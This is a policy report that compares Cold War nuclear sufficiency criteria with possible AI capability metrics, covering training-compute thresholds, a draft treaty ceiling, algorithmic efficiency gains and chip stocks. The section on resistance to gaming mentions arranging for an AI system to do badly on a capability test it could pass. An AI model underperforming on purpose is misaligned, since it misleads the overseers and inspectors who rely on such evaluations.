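# Sufficiency Metrics for AI Capability in Deterrence and Arms Control

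## What "enough" meant for nuclear weapons and what it would have to mean for AI

A sufficiency metric is a quantity with a stated level at which a state has enough for its security and gains little by adding more. The idea took shape during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union held nuclear weapons largely to deter each other by persuading the other side's leaders that an attack would fail or would bring them more loss than gain. Weapons cost money, and a growing arsenal alarms the rival country, so planners wanted to know how many weapons were enough to deter an attack. Arms-control negotiators needed to know this too, because a government is unlikely to sign a limit that leaves it with less than it believes it needs.

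Strategists have begun to ask how much artificial intelligence is enough, or too much, as they did with nuclear weapons. One proposal would have states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, while others would cap the computing power that goes into AI. Each proposal depends on the answer. Nuclear planners tied their answer to something they could count, and their method shows what a countable quantity in AI would have to do.

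### Assured destruction

Later writers on how much nuclear capability is enough usually start from the answer given by Robert McNamara, the U.S. secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968. In a November 1962 memorandum to President Kennedy, partly reprinted by the Natural Resources Defense Council, McNamara wrote that nobody could say precisely how much destruction the United States had to be able to threaten. But it seemed reasonable to assume, he wrote, that killing 25 percent of the Soviet population (55 million people) and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would finish the Soviet Union as a national society. The ability to do that should therefore deter. McNamara called this capability assured destruction and held that any weapons beyond it had to be justified by limiting the damage to the United States if war came anyway.

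The percentages later fell. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, gives them as 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry, as does the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the strategic thinking of the period. That note draws on *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had both worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* quotes them describing the criterion as a judgment by McNamara that two presidents accepted and Congress did not dispute.

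McNamara's draft memorandum *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965) defines assured destruction as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor or combination of aggressors, with or without warning, even after absorbing a first strike. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. The relevant measure was therefore the number of weapons that would reach their targets in retaliation, which could be far smaller than the number in the stockpile.

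Planners expressed that number in equivalent megatons. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT. The area a bomb flattens grows more slowly than its yield, roughly as the yield to the power of two-thirds, so a one-megaton weapon has ten times the yield of a 100-kiloton weapon but destroys only about 4.6 times the area. Equivalent megatons put large and small bombs on one scale by raising each bomb's yield in megatons to the two-thirds power before adding the results.

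McNamara's table of results, which the Natural Resources Defense Council also reprinted, contains the classic example of saturation, meaning that past some level, more of a thing adds almost no security whatever the rival has. Four hundred one-megaton warheads delivered on Soviet cities would kill 28 percent of the population, if the Soviets had only limited fallout shelters, and destroy 74 percent of industry. Eight hundred would kill 39 percent and destroy 77 percent. Doubling the attack adds only three percentage points to the industry destroyed because, once the large cities are destroyed, each further warhead hits a smaller one. Beyond about 850 warheads, the attacker is bombing towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

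This levelling-off near 400 megatons became famous as the "knee" of the curve. The knee is sharp for industry. The first 100 megatons destroy half of it, while between 400 and 800 each additional 100 destroys less than one percentage point more. Deaths level off much more gradually. The first 100 megatons kill 11 percent of the population, and between 400 and 800 each additional 100 still kills almost 3 percent. Someone who cared only about deaths could have drawn the line well above or well below 400. The official figures also varied. For 100 delivered megatons, McNamara's table gives 11 percent of the population killed and 50 percent of industry destroyed, while Enthoven and Smith give 15 and 59 percent. For 200, the table gives 19 and 65 percent, while Enthoven and Smith give 21 and 72 percent. In McNamara's 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, 400 weapons would destroy over a third of the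 population but only half of industry.

Critics thought the calculation called for far more weapons than were needed. Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985), in *Reducing U.S. and Soviet nuclear arsenals*, pointed out that McNamara's death tolls seemed to leave out radioactive fallout and the effect of economic collapse on the survivors. They estimated that blast and fire from about 50 equivalent megatons would destroy half the urban area of the Soviet Union. They also cited McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, who held that real political leaders do not reason from such curves. Bundy wrote that a leader would see one hydrogen bomb on one city as a catastrophic blunder, and a hundred bombs on a hundred cities as "unthinkable". Military officers had offered low numbers too. According to Brookings' *How Much Was Enough*, General Maxwell Taylor thought in 1960 that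 a few hundred missiles were sufficient, and Admiral Arleigh Burke believed in 1957 that 232 warheads could destroy the Soviet Union, though he wanted a fleet of 45 missile submarines so that enough warheads would survive an attack.

These estimates differ severalfold, but where a curve is nearly flat, a planner who picks the wrong point on it loses little. The more serious disagreement was over whether the weapons were meant to punish the enemy or disarm it. While the Navy argued for its 232 missiles, Feiveson and colleagues note, the Strategic Air Command was adding 645 Soviet airfields to its target list, and by the mid-1960s the American arsenal held about 30,000 weapons. The number of cities limits how large a force meant to punish needs to be, but a force meant to disarm the enemy gets a new target each time the enemy builds something. Politics also influenced the size of the force.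 Bundy, quoted by Arms Control Wonk, recalled that McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based type, because Congress would find the number acceptably large. The Air Force had wanted anywhere from 2,400 to 10,000.

### Strategic sufficiency

By 1969 Soviet forces were catching up and the two governments were preparing the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). At a press conference on 27 January that year, a reporter asked the new president, Richard Nixon, what superiority could mean when both sides could already destroy each other. Nixon (1969), in *The President's News Conference*, answered that parity did not guarantee peace, since wars usually occur when each side thinks it can win, and that superiority would push the weaker side into an arms race. He preferred the word "sufficiency", which his adviser Henry Kissinger had been using. According to Arms Control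 Wonk (2013), Moscow would never negotiate on the basis of American superiority and the hawks in Washington refused to give it up, so the administration also needed a term that both could accept.

Five months later Nixon fixed its meaning. The National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969) contains four requirements for American forces, which in shortened form are:

1. to keep high confidence that the second-strike capability is enough to deter an all-out surprise attack on American strategic forces;
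2. to leave the Soviet Union no incentive to strike first in a crisis;
3. to make sure that a nuclear war would not cost the United States "significantly more" lives and industry than it cost the Soviet Union;
4. to deploy defences that hold the damage from small attacks or accidental launches to a low level.

Kissinger had urged Nixon to have the Council endorse the criteria because they would give clear guidelines for SALT, according to a footnote in the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*. The criteria are clear about aims but contain no numbers. The requirement on comparative damage also differs in kind from McNamara's criterion. Assured destruction is a measure of the damage American forces could do to the Soviet Union, whereas comparative damage weighs that against the damage Soviet forces could do to the United States. The Soviet government could therefore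 push the United States below "enough" by building shelters, without damaging a single American missile. In McNamara's table, a nationwide Soviet shelter programme cuts the deaths from 400 megatons from 28 percent of the population to 21 percent. Nixon recognised the problem and asked at the Council meeting for civil defence to count in the assessment of each side's capability. So the official American definition of sufficiency was already partly relative in 1969.

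*The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*, a later statement of the policy, moved further from McNamara. It rejected planning forces solely on a "finite" and "theoretical" capacity to inflict casualties as inconsistent with the political meaning of sufficiency. It also held that American forces should not be of a number or kind that the Soviet Union could reasonably take for preparation to disarm it. Having enough thus came to include limits on forces that would make the other side feel unsafe. Nixon could then report, according to Time's *Nixon's World*, that both powers had reached sufficiency, even though the Soviet Union had 1,440 intercontinental missiles to America's 1,054.

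Sufficiency did not determine which weapons to build. At its June 1969 meeting, the Council discussed MIRVs, multiple warheads carried on one missile and aimed at separate targets. Nixon wondered why they mattered, since "enough is enough" on payload, and asked whether they were meant to hit more targets. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said they were.

### What there is to count in AI

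Repeating the exercise for AI first requires a unit of measurement. A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. Developers train it by running it over enormous amounts of data while a computer gradually adjusts its internal numbers until the outputs become useful. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in this process. It measures the effort spent on training and only indirectly the capability that results.

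The operations run on AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. A state's or company's stock of chips matters for both training models and running them, since the same chips can do both. A finished model is a file that its owner can copy at almost no cost, but the available chips limit how many copies can work at once and how long each can spend on a problem. Unlike a warhead, a model can be used repeatedly.

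Compute and chips are inputs. Testers use structured tests, called capability evaluations, to learn what a model can do. They might give the model software with a hidden flaw and record whether it finds a way to exploit the flaw, or give it a research problem and grade the result. Observers also speak of one side's lead, meaning how far its best AI is ahead of the other's, usually in months.

Two more terms explain why some strategists treat such measurements as matters of national survival. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Intelligence recursion is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. If each generation of systems built the next one faster or better, a modest initial lead could grow into a very large one, perhaps into a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that no rival could resist it. Whether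 recursion would accelerate in this way is disputed, but the possibility alone makes sufficiency harder to define, because a state that believes in it will take even a small lag seriously.

A warhead of known yield has a known physical effect on a city, and McNamara's damage curve flattened because the Soviet Union had a limited number of cities. AI affects security in many ways at once, through cyberattack and cyberdefence, intelligence analysis, weapons design and economic growth. For most of these, a finite set of targets is hard to identify, though one may exist. Some tasks are bounded. For example, a state whose submarines and missiles would survive anything a rival's AI could do against them might not need equally good AI to stay safe. Anyone who proposes a sufficiency metric therefore has to name the task and show where it ends.

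### Sufficiency, parity and superiority

Superiority and parity compare one side's level with the other's, while sufficiency compares a side's level with what a job requires. Any combination can occur. In 1985, by the count of Feiveson and colleagues, the United States had 20,792 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union 19,701. The two were close to parity, and each had about ten times the 2,000 warheads that Feiveson and colleagues considered adequate for deterrence. Nixon's report of the missile balance shows sufficiency without parity. Two states could also have equal forces that are both insufficient, because each could destroy the other's by striking first.

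A level on a metric can serve as a floor, a ceiling or a trigger, and conflating the three causes much confusion. A floor is the least a state needs. McNamara's criterion was a floor because it required a force "at least large enough", in the words of the Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, measured under the worst plausible conditions for the outbreak of war. A ceiling is the most an agreement allows. The 2,000 warheads of the 1985 proposal would have been a ceiling for both superpowers. A trigger is the point at which a rival would act, through a pre-emptive strike, sabotage or some lesser step. Cold War leaders rarely announced a trigger, but the promise not to field a force that looked able to disarm the Soviet Union presupposed that Moscow would do something dangerous at some level.

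For an arrangement to hold, each state's floor must be at or below the ceiling, or it will not sign, and the ceiling must be below the trigger, or a state could provoke an attack while keeping to the agreement. If the least that one state needs is more than its rival will tolerate, no ceiling can satisfy both. The three thresholds also require different evidence. A government can check its own floor in private, but a ceiling is worth little unless outsiders can verify compliance, and anyone relying on a trigger must detect the crossing early enough to act.

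### The saturation test

The property that made assured destruction work can be put in a line of mathematics. McNamara never wrote it this way, but the reasoning is there in the memoranda. Let a be a state's own level on some metric, b its rival's level, and V(a, b) the security the state enjoys at those two levels. The metric passes the saturation test if there is a level a* such that

V(a*, b) is acceptable for every b that the rival can reach.

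Above a*, V should also be nearly flat in a, or the state will still have a reason to keep building. The state must choose a* first, and that level must be enough whatever b the rival then chooses. If instead each b only has some larger a that would restore security, the result is an arms race.

Nuclear forces pass, on a condition. Suppose a state has a warheads, of which a fraction s survives a first strike and a fraction p then gets through the enemy's defences, each with a destructive power of e equivalent megatons. The retaliation amounts to a × s × p × e. If R is the retaliation that deters, the state has enough at

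a* = R / (s × p × e),

with s and p at the lowest values the rival can force on it. This is a finite number as long as the rival cannot push s or p close to zero. In the 1985 proposal of Feiveson and colleagues, a is 2,000, e is about 0.2 and roughly half the warheads survive, which leaves 200 equivalent megatons before any allowance for misfires or defences. That is four times what they thought would destroy half the urban area of the Soviet Union. They added the detail that matters most for the test: the surviving half depended mainly on how many submarines were at sea and how many bombers were on alert, and hardly on how many warheads the attacker fired. The rival's b had almost dropped out of the sum.

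How many weapons were enough depended more on Soviet forces for some kinds of weapon than for others. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara compared the ten-year cost of a thousand pounds of payload that would survive a Soviet attack and still work. On Minuteman II missiles in fixed silos, it was $6.9 million after a light attack and $62 million after a heavy one. On Polaris submarines, it was $31.8 million in both cases. A planner who relied on silos would have had to keep adding to them as Soviet forces grew, while one who relied on submarines could settle on a fixed number. Saturation was therefore something engineers and navies produced, not a natural property of nuclear weapons, and McNamara kept paying to maintain it. The same memorandum contains plans for new warheads and decoys in case the Soviet Union built a missile defence, which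 McNamara estimated would cost $25 billion.

The other aim of the period, limiting damage to one's own country, fails the test. In the 1965 draft, McNamara considered a package of missile defences, interceptors and other measures that would have cost $28.1 billion on top of the $16.8 billion for assured destruction. Even with this package, and even if the Soviet force grew only as much as intelligence then expected, a Soviet first strike in 1975 would still have killed 80 to 95 million Americans. The Soviets could also cancel any improvement for much less than it cost the United States, so whatever level of defence America chose, they could build a force that made it inadequate.

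A purely comparative metric fails if each state requires a lead over the other, because both cannot lead at once. Suppose security depends only on the difference a − b, where a and b are the two states' levels of armament, and each state feels safe only with a lead of at least m, where m > 0. The first state then needs a − b ≥ m and the second needs b − a ≥ m. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2m, which is impossible because m is positive. The two states therefore cannot both feel safe at any level of armament, however friendly they are. A shared ceiling does not help, since neither state could exceed it to obtain its margin. The same argument applies to ratios, because taking logarithms turns a ratio into a difference.

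The one way out is for each side to tolerate a deficit of up to t, so that both are safe whenever the gap is no larger than t. This is approximate parity. It can be a good basis for an agreement, and Nixon's requirement on comparative damage has this form because it says "significantly more". But it still supplies no a*. Either side can take away the other's security by moving more than t ahead, so each has to keep watching the other.

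### The tests for an AI metric

Saturation is one of six tests that the sections below apply to each candidate metric. The tests are this report's own, and no government or treaty has adopted them. Each of the other five addresses a problem that nuclear planners faced.

A metric needs a link to real security, because it can saturate and still measure the wrong thing. Feiveson and colleagues worried less about whether warheads would survive than about whether the people and cables needed to order their use would. The designers of the American command system thought that, even after an expensive upgrade, it could withstand at most a few hundred warheads before losing control of the arsenal. The United States had far more than enough weapons by count, but it might have been unable to use them deliberately. The corresponding worry for AI is that a state could score well on compute or tests but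 be unable to use its AI to protect its power grid or armed forces.

Both sides must be able to reach the sufficient level at the same time. A metric that defines "enough" solely as a lead over the rival fails this test because both sides cannot lead at once. Other metrics can fail in practice, for instance when the minimum capability one state considers enough is above the level that would trigger a response from its rival. Assured destruction did well on this test because one superpower's ability to retaliate did not reduce the other's, provided neither built forces that threatened the other's submarines and silos.

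Checkability is whether a rival or an inspector can establish the level from outside. At the 1969 Council meeting, Nixon told officials to assume that the Soviets would cheat. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, reported that clouds permanently covered more than half of the areas his agency had to search, but he thought it would probably notice in time if the Soviets cheated enough to "alter the strategic balance". This standard is less strict than perfect detection, but it is reasonable under saturation, because fifty hidden missiles change nothing when both sides are far along the flat part of the curve. Where security depends on a narrow lead, even a small violation may matter, so inspectors have to find small violations too.

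The level should also mean the same thing from year to year. When McNamara's staff counted American missiles in the early 1960s, each missile carried one warhead of about a megaton. By 1985, after the introduction of MIRVs, 1,398 Soviet intercontinental missiles carried 6,420 warheads and 1,023 American ones carried 2,126, so the number of missiles no longer showed how many warheads a side had. Damage estimates also changed with the planners' definitions. In 1965 they dropped war industries as a separate element in the definition of Soviet industrial capacity, and the estimated industrial damage fell although no bomb or factory had changed. AI changes much faster than missiles did, so a level set in FLOPs or test scores may soon mean something different.

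Resistance to gaming, finally, concerns whether a state can satisfy the letter of a limit while keeping the capability it was meant to restrict. When the Council discussed a ban on MIRVs, Gerard Smith, the head of the arms-control agency, asked whether American intelligence would not notice Soviet test firings. Wheeler replied that the Soviets could test the device on a medium-range missile. Feiveson and colleagues saw a similar loophole in their own proposal and warned against fitting the smaller number of warheads with larger explosive charges. AI developers can similarly divide one training run into several, shift computation from training to when the model is used, or arrange for a system to do badly on a test it could pass.

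## Training compute and chip stocks

Training compute is the closest thing in AI to a warhead count, because outsiders can often estimate it from two facts about a model. They need the number of parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the amount of training data. For a language model the data is text cut into tokens, pieces that average a little less than a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce an output, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. So

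training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. When a company keeps such figures secret, analysts estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the fraction of that speed the run achieved, and the length of the run.

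Training compute for the largest models has risen about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, the compute used in the largest run grows tenfold in about 17 months.

### Thresholds in law

Two laws already impose duties on AI developers based on training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Developers of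 these models must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks.

Under both laws, a company may train as large a model as it can afford, provided it does the required paperwork and testing. The thresholds don't limit military power either, since the European law exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Californian law regulates companies. Regulators use the thresholds to decide which developers to look at. A rough number is good enough for that, because a mistake leads to some needless paperwork or a missed report, and lawmakers can change the threshold later. A number that two rival powers rely on for their safety has to meet a higher standard.

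### Ceilings proposed for treaties

The most detailed proposal for such a number comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the danger of human extinction from AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The limits in it are:

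- no training run above 10^24 FLOP;
- no post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, where post-training means any further training of a finished model, including every model that exists when the treaty takes effect;
- approval by American and Chinese inspectors, on site, for any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP;
- no cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside declared and monitored facilities, the H100 being an Nvidia chip that serves as the usual unit of AI computing power.

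The main limit is below the amount of training compute developers had already used. DeepSeek-V3 exceeds it more than threefold, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that reliably before training it, so they limited compute instead. Nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous either, so they chose a level at which they expect models to be harmless with present algorithms, with some room for algorithms to improve. The lower limit on post-training addresses the models already above the main limit. Anyone can download many of these, so a treaty cannot stop people from using them, but it might stop anyone from making them much stronger.

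Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed on low-precision arithmetic need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of the permitted size could therefore reach 10^22, the level that requires inspectors, but would find 10^24, the banned level, impractical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the rule by accident.

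Scher and colleagues derived their ceiling of 10^24 FLOP from a judgement about when AI becomes dangerous to everyone. They did not ask what the floor should be, which in the terms of nuclear planning is how much AI the United States or China needs to feel safe from the other. This gap matters less because their proposal lets both countries keep using the models they already have. They accept that the United States would give up its technological lead.

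Aguirre proposes a looser scheme in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). An international agency would agree on computation limits with the signatories and could lower them later to compensate for better algorithms. Both proposals thus allow the limits to change.

### What a fixed ceiling buys later

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical caps, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. An explosion of 150 kilotons was the same in 1990 as in 1974. An operation in a training run has no such fixed effect. Developers keep finding better algorithms and better data, so each year they need fewer operations to reach the same capability. If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, then after t years a ceiling of C FLOP buys what

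C × g^t

bought when the parties signed.

If efficiency triples each year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use, then after two years training at the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would produce the capability that required 9 × 10^24 FLOP at signature. The ceiling was initially a fifth of the roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP used to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, but after two years it would permit a stronger model than gpt-oss-120B. To keep capability at its original level, the parties would have to lower the ceiling to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP and cut the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to fewer than two. After a third year, the cluster limit would have to be less than one chip.

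As algorithms improve, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. They would therefore ban research on better AI algorithms as well as large training runs. Their draft also lets the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. If either government benefited from weaker limits, it could restore the old ones by withholding approval.

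The rate at which the ceiling erodes is very uncertain. In the latest estimate, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four earlier estimates to get 0.92 log points a year, or a factor of about 2.5. Half the weight is on the falling price of running a model that reaches a given score on a science test, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the algorithmic part of such price falls at about threefold a year. The component most relevant to a treaty on training is an estimate that the compute needed for the initial training of a language model halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2.7 a year.

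Other estimates are much higher. In February 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published Anson Ho's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho guessed about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who helped write the draft treaty, gives higher figures still. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher identified the models that had set a new low for the training compute used to reach that score. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year under one averaging method and about 60 under another. Scher expected a twentyfold fall over the following year.

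The last column of the table shows how long it would take before a training run capped at 10^24 FLOP could match the capability of Grok 4, a 2025 xAI model that Epoch AI estimates took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. This assumes that progress continues at the same rate under the treaty.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What a fixed ceiling buys after two years | Years until 10^24 FLOP matches 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
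| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 6.3× | 6.8 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3× | 9× | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 100× | 2.7 |
| MIRI | 20× | 400× | 2.1 |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. The lower ones mostly describe initial training up to 2023, while the higher ones include recent models and some of the gains from post-training. Scher was also measuring catch-up, which is how quickly someone can repeat another developer's results with little compute. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know that the goal is reachable and can learn from the leader's model. It is arguably the better guide for a treaty that freezes the frontier, since the worry is how soon a small training run could reproduce the strongest models that existed when the treaty was signed.

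The high estimates rest on little data. Scher's results for individual score levels ranged from a twofold yearly gain to about a 30,000-fold one. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* on the forum LessWrong objected that such scattered results showed that the method was unreliable, and suspected that newer models do better partly because their developers train them towards the benchmarks. The same reader agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes a similar calculation and also calls it unreliable. It found yearly reductions between twofold and 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. The statistical models behind the lower estimates also have a weakness. Ho's earlier work assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time, and Epoch AI reports a critic's calculation that dropping this assumption could make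 growth as much as nine times slower.

A low enough ceiling might erode more slowly than any of the figures in the table. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), some improvements help large runs far more than small ones. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed only about 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field as a whole. Tadepalli uses this research to put the gain that does not depend on scale at only 9 percent a year. If nothing else improved, models trained under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would take almost 70 years to match Grok 4. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and extrapolating them to 10^23 gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, so the slow erosion at small scales is weak evidence about a ceiling of 10^24.

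The same experiments suggest that progress comes in jumps. The switch around 2017 to the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, accounts for 72 percent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of compute. Scher and colleagues cite a smaller saving from the Transformer, 7.2-fold, but even that is nearly two years of progress at once. If an agency lowered the ceiling on a schedule, the next such change would leave the ceiling too high.

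A treaty designer who accepts Ho's interval has to plan for the compute allowed under a ceiling to become between 4 and 2,500 times as effective after two years. A ceiling low enough to allow for fast progress would ban a great deal of harmless work, while one that assumes slow progress risks the outcome the treaty exists to prevent.

### Compute outside the count

A count of training operations also misses some of the ways to make AI stronger, such as shifting compute to a different stage of training. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than the earlier, weaker GPT-4.5 because, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains, it focused on post-training a smaller model. Ranking the two by training compute would place the weaker model higher. The MIRI draft counts post-training compute, so it would detect a large amount of post-training, but each operation spent there may add more capability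 than one spent in initial training. Epoch AI lists individual post-training techniques that each improved capability as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would have.

Developers can also use compute after training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and the same model often gives a better answer when allowed to work longer. On some science and mathematics tests, the early reasoning models did about as well as older models would have done with ten times the training compute. The compute used to answer does not count towards the 10^24 FLOP threshold. Scher and colleagues recognise this and say that controls on running models would have to be more invasive. They hope instead to halt training before anyone has a model dangerous to run, so the treaty's timing matters as much as its thresholds.

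Copying a model through distillation takes even less compute. The developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance for 3 percent of the compute. The usual accounting counts only the small model's own training and omits the compute that went into the large one. Epoch AI notes that distillation cannot by itself push beyond the strongest existing model, so under a treaty it would mainly spread capability that someone already had. But dozens of models above the proposed ceiling already exist. A state could use one of them to generate training data for a new model trained with less than 10^22 FLOP, which the draft allows without approval.

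### Could training compute define enough?

Any number of states can stay under 10^24 FLOP at the same time, so a ceiling on training compute passes the joint reachability test, which a required lead fails. The ceiling also limits what a rival may do, which helps with the saturation test.

But the treaty equalises only compute, and capability depends on compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If that efficiency triples each year and one country is a year ahead, two training runs of the same size will differ as much as if that country had used three times the compute. Neither country can detect this gap from the FLOP count. A state that relied on the ceiling for its security would still have to monitor its rival's research, and there would be no fixed level at which its own capability was sufficient.

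The compute figures don't establish a floor either. To set one, a planner would need a bounded task, as destroying Soviet cities was for McNamara, and a reliable way to convert FLOP into success at that task. Experts' estimates of how much this conversion changes each year range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 50. The metric fails the test of stable meaning by a wide margin, so it is hard to say whether it saturates.

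The draft closes the simplest loophole, which is to split one large run into several. It sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of a finished model. Ten such runs, each just under the limit, would still add up to nearly the amount banned in a single run, so inspectors would have to notice the pattern and refuse approval. Relying on their judgment weakens the appeal of a compute limit, which was that it is easy to define and measure.

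### China's critical mass

Counting chips avoids some of these problems, because a cap on chips applies no matter how a developer divides computing work between training a model and running it.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes an argument about chips that closely resembles nuclear sufficiency. Harithas argues that China needs enough chips in one place for at least one of its companies to train a model as good as the best American one, and that it does not need parity with the United States, as in nuclear deterrence. Harithas therefore considers national totals the wrong measure. The paper projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, of which 2.7 million were Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market and 1.9 million came from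 the Chinese company Huawei. The Chinese total left out smuggled chips. On this count the United States was ahead by three to one, and by more in computing power because its chips were better.

Harithas believed that China already had that mass. The leading American training runs used about 100,000 chips, the number in xAI's Memphis cluster and roughly 2 percent of the Chinese total. China might also keep pace as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips, and perhaps to a million. A million would be 22 percent of the stock, a large share for one project but conceivable for a government willing to direct its companies' hardware.

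The argument has the shape of the saturation test. Let a be a state's chip stock, f the share of it that the state can bring to bear on a single training run, and M the number of chips that a frontier run requires. The state has enough when f × a ≥ M, so the sufficient stock is

a* = M / f.

If M were fixed, a* would not change even if the rival bought ten million more chips. Harithas explains why M is rising. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips in 2023, and training a single frontier model may take millions by 2030 if current trends continue. China will then need ever more chips "just to have a seat at the table", and a mix of smuggled, modified and domestically made chips will no longer be enough. Harithas thinks American export controls should aim to raise this minimum.

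M is the size of the largest American run, so critical mass means parity in the largest training run. If b is the American stock and f′ is the share that goes into that run, then M = f′ × b and a* = (f′/f) × b. China's sufficient level therefore rises in direct proportion to America's stock, whereas the attacker's forces drop out of the nuclear sum.

A country with less computing power can partly compensate by concentrating it on one project. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of seven to one. If American companies split their chips among many projects, China can still match the largest of them by pooling its own. But if a single American training run uses more than about 14 percent of American computing power, China could not match it even with every chip it has.

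Evidence from 2026 suggests that the amount of compute required is growing faster than China's ability to assemble it. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 300,000 by June 2025. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 81,000 in November 2026, 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a projected 141,000 for the site in early 2028. If the record keeps doubling at the same rate, Horinger will by then have less than 3 percent of the largest data centre's capacity, despite its expansion.

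One site is not enough to judge what China can do, because there may be others, and Harithas mentions reports that Chinese developers already spread training over several data centres. Chip supply will remain tight, however. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output in 2028 would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China made for it.

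Better algorithms help China by lowering the number of chips needed for a given capability. They do not lower the number needed to match a rival that has the same algorithms and a larger cluster. Whether China has enough chips therefore depends on its goal. The critical mass for reproducing last year's best model shrinks every year, so a state with a modest stock will reach it after a delay, but the critical mass for matching this year's best model grows. Harithas is concerned with matching the best model, since the essay describes a race for artificial general intelligence and strategists who expect the first country to achieve it to dominate for a century. A government that did not believe in so large a prize could settle for reproducing last year's best model.

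### A stock that is mostly new

A limit on chips would also have to cope with the industry's rapid growth. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The rate was about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, though they are not statistically significant. The world's total AI computing power, as opposed to new sales, grew 2.6-fold in a year by the November estimate, so more than 60 percent of it was less than a year old. A country that held half of the total and then bought nothing would have held about a fifth a year later.

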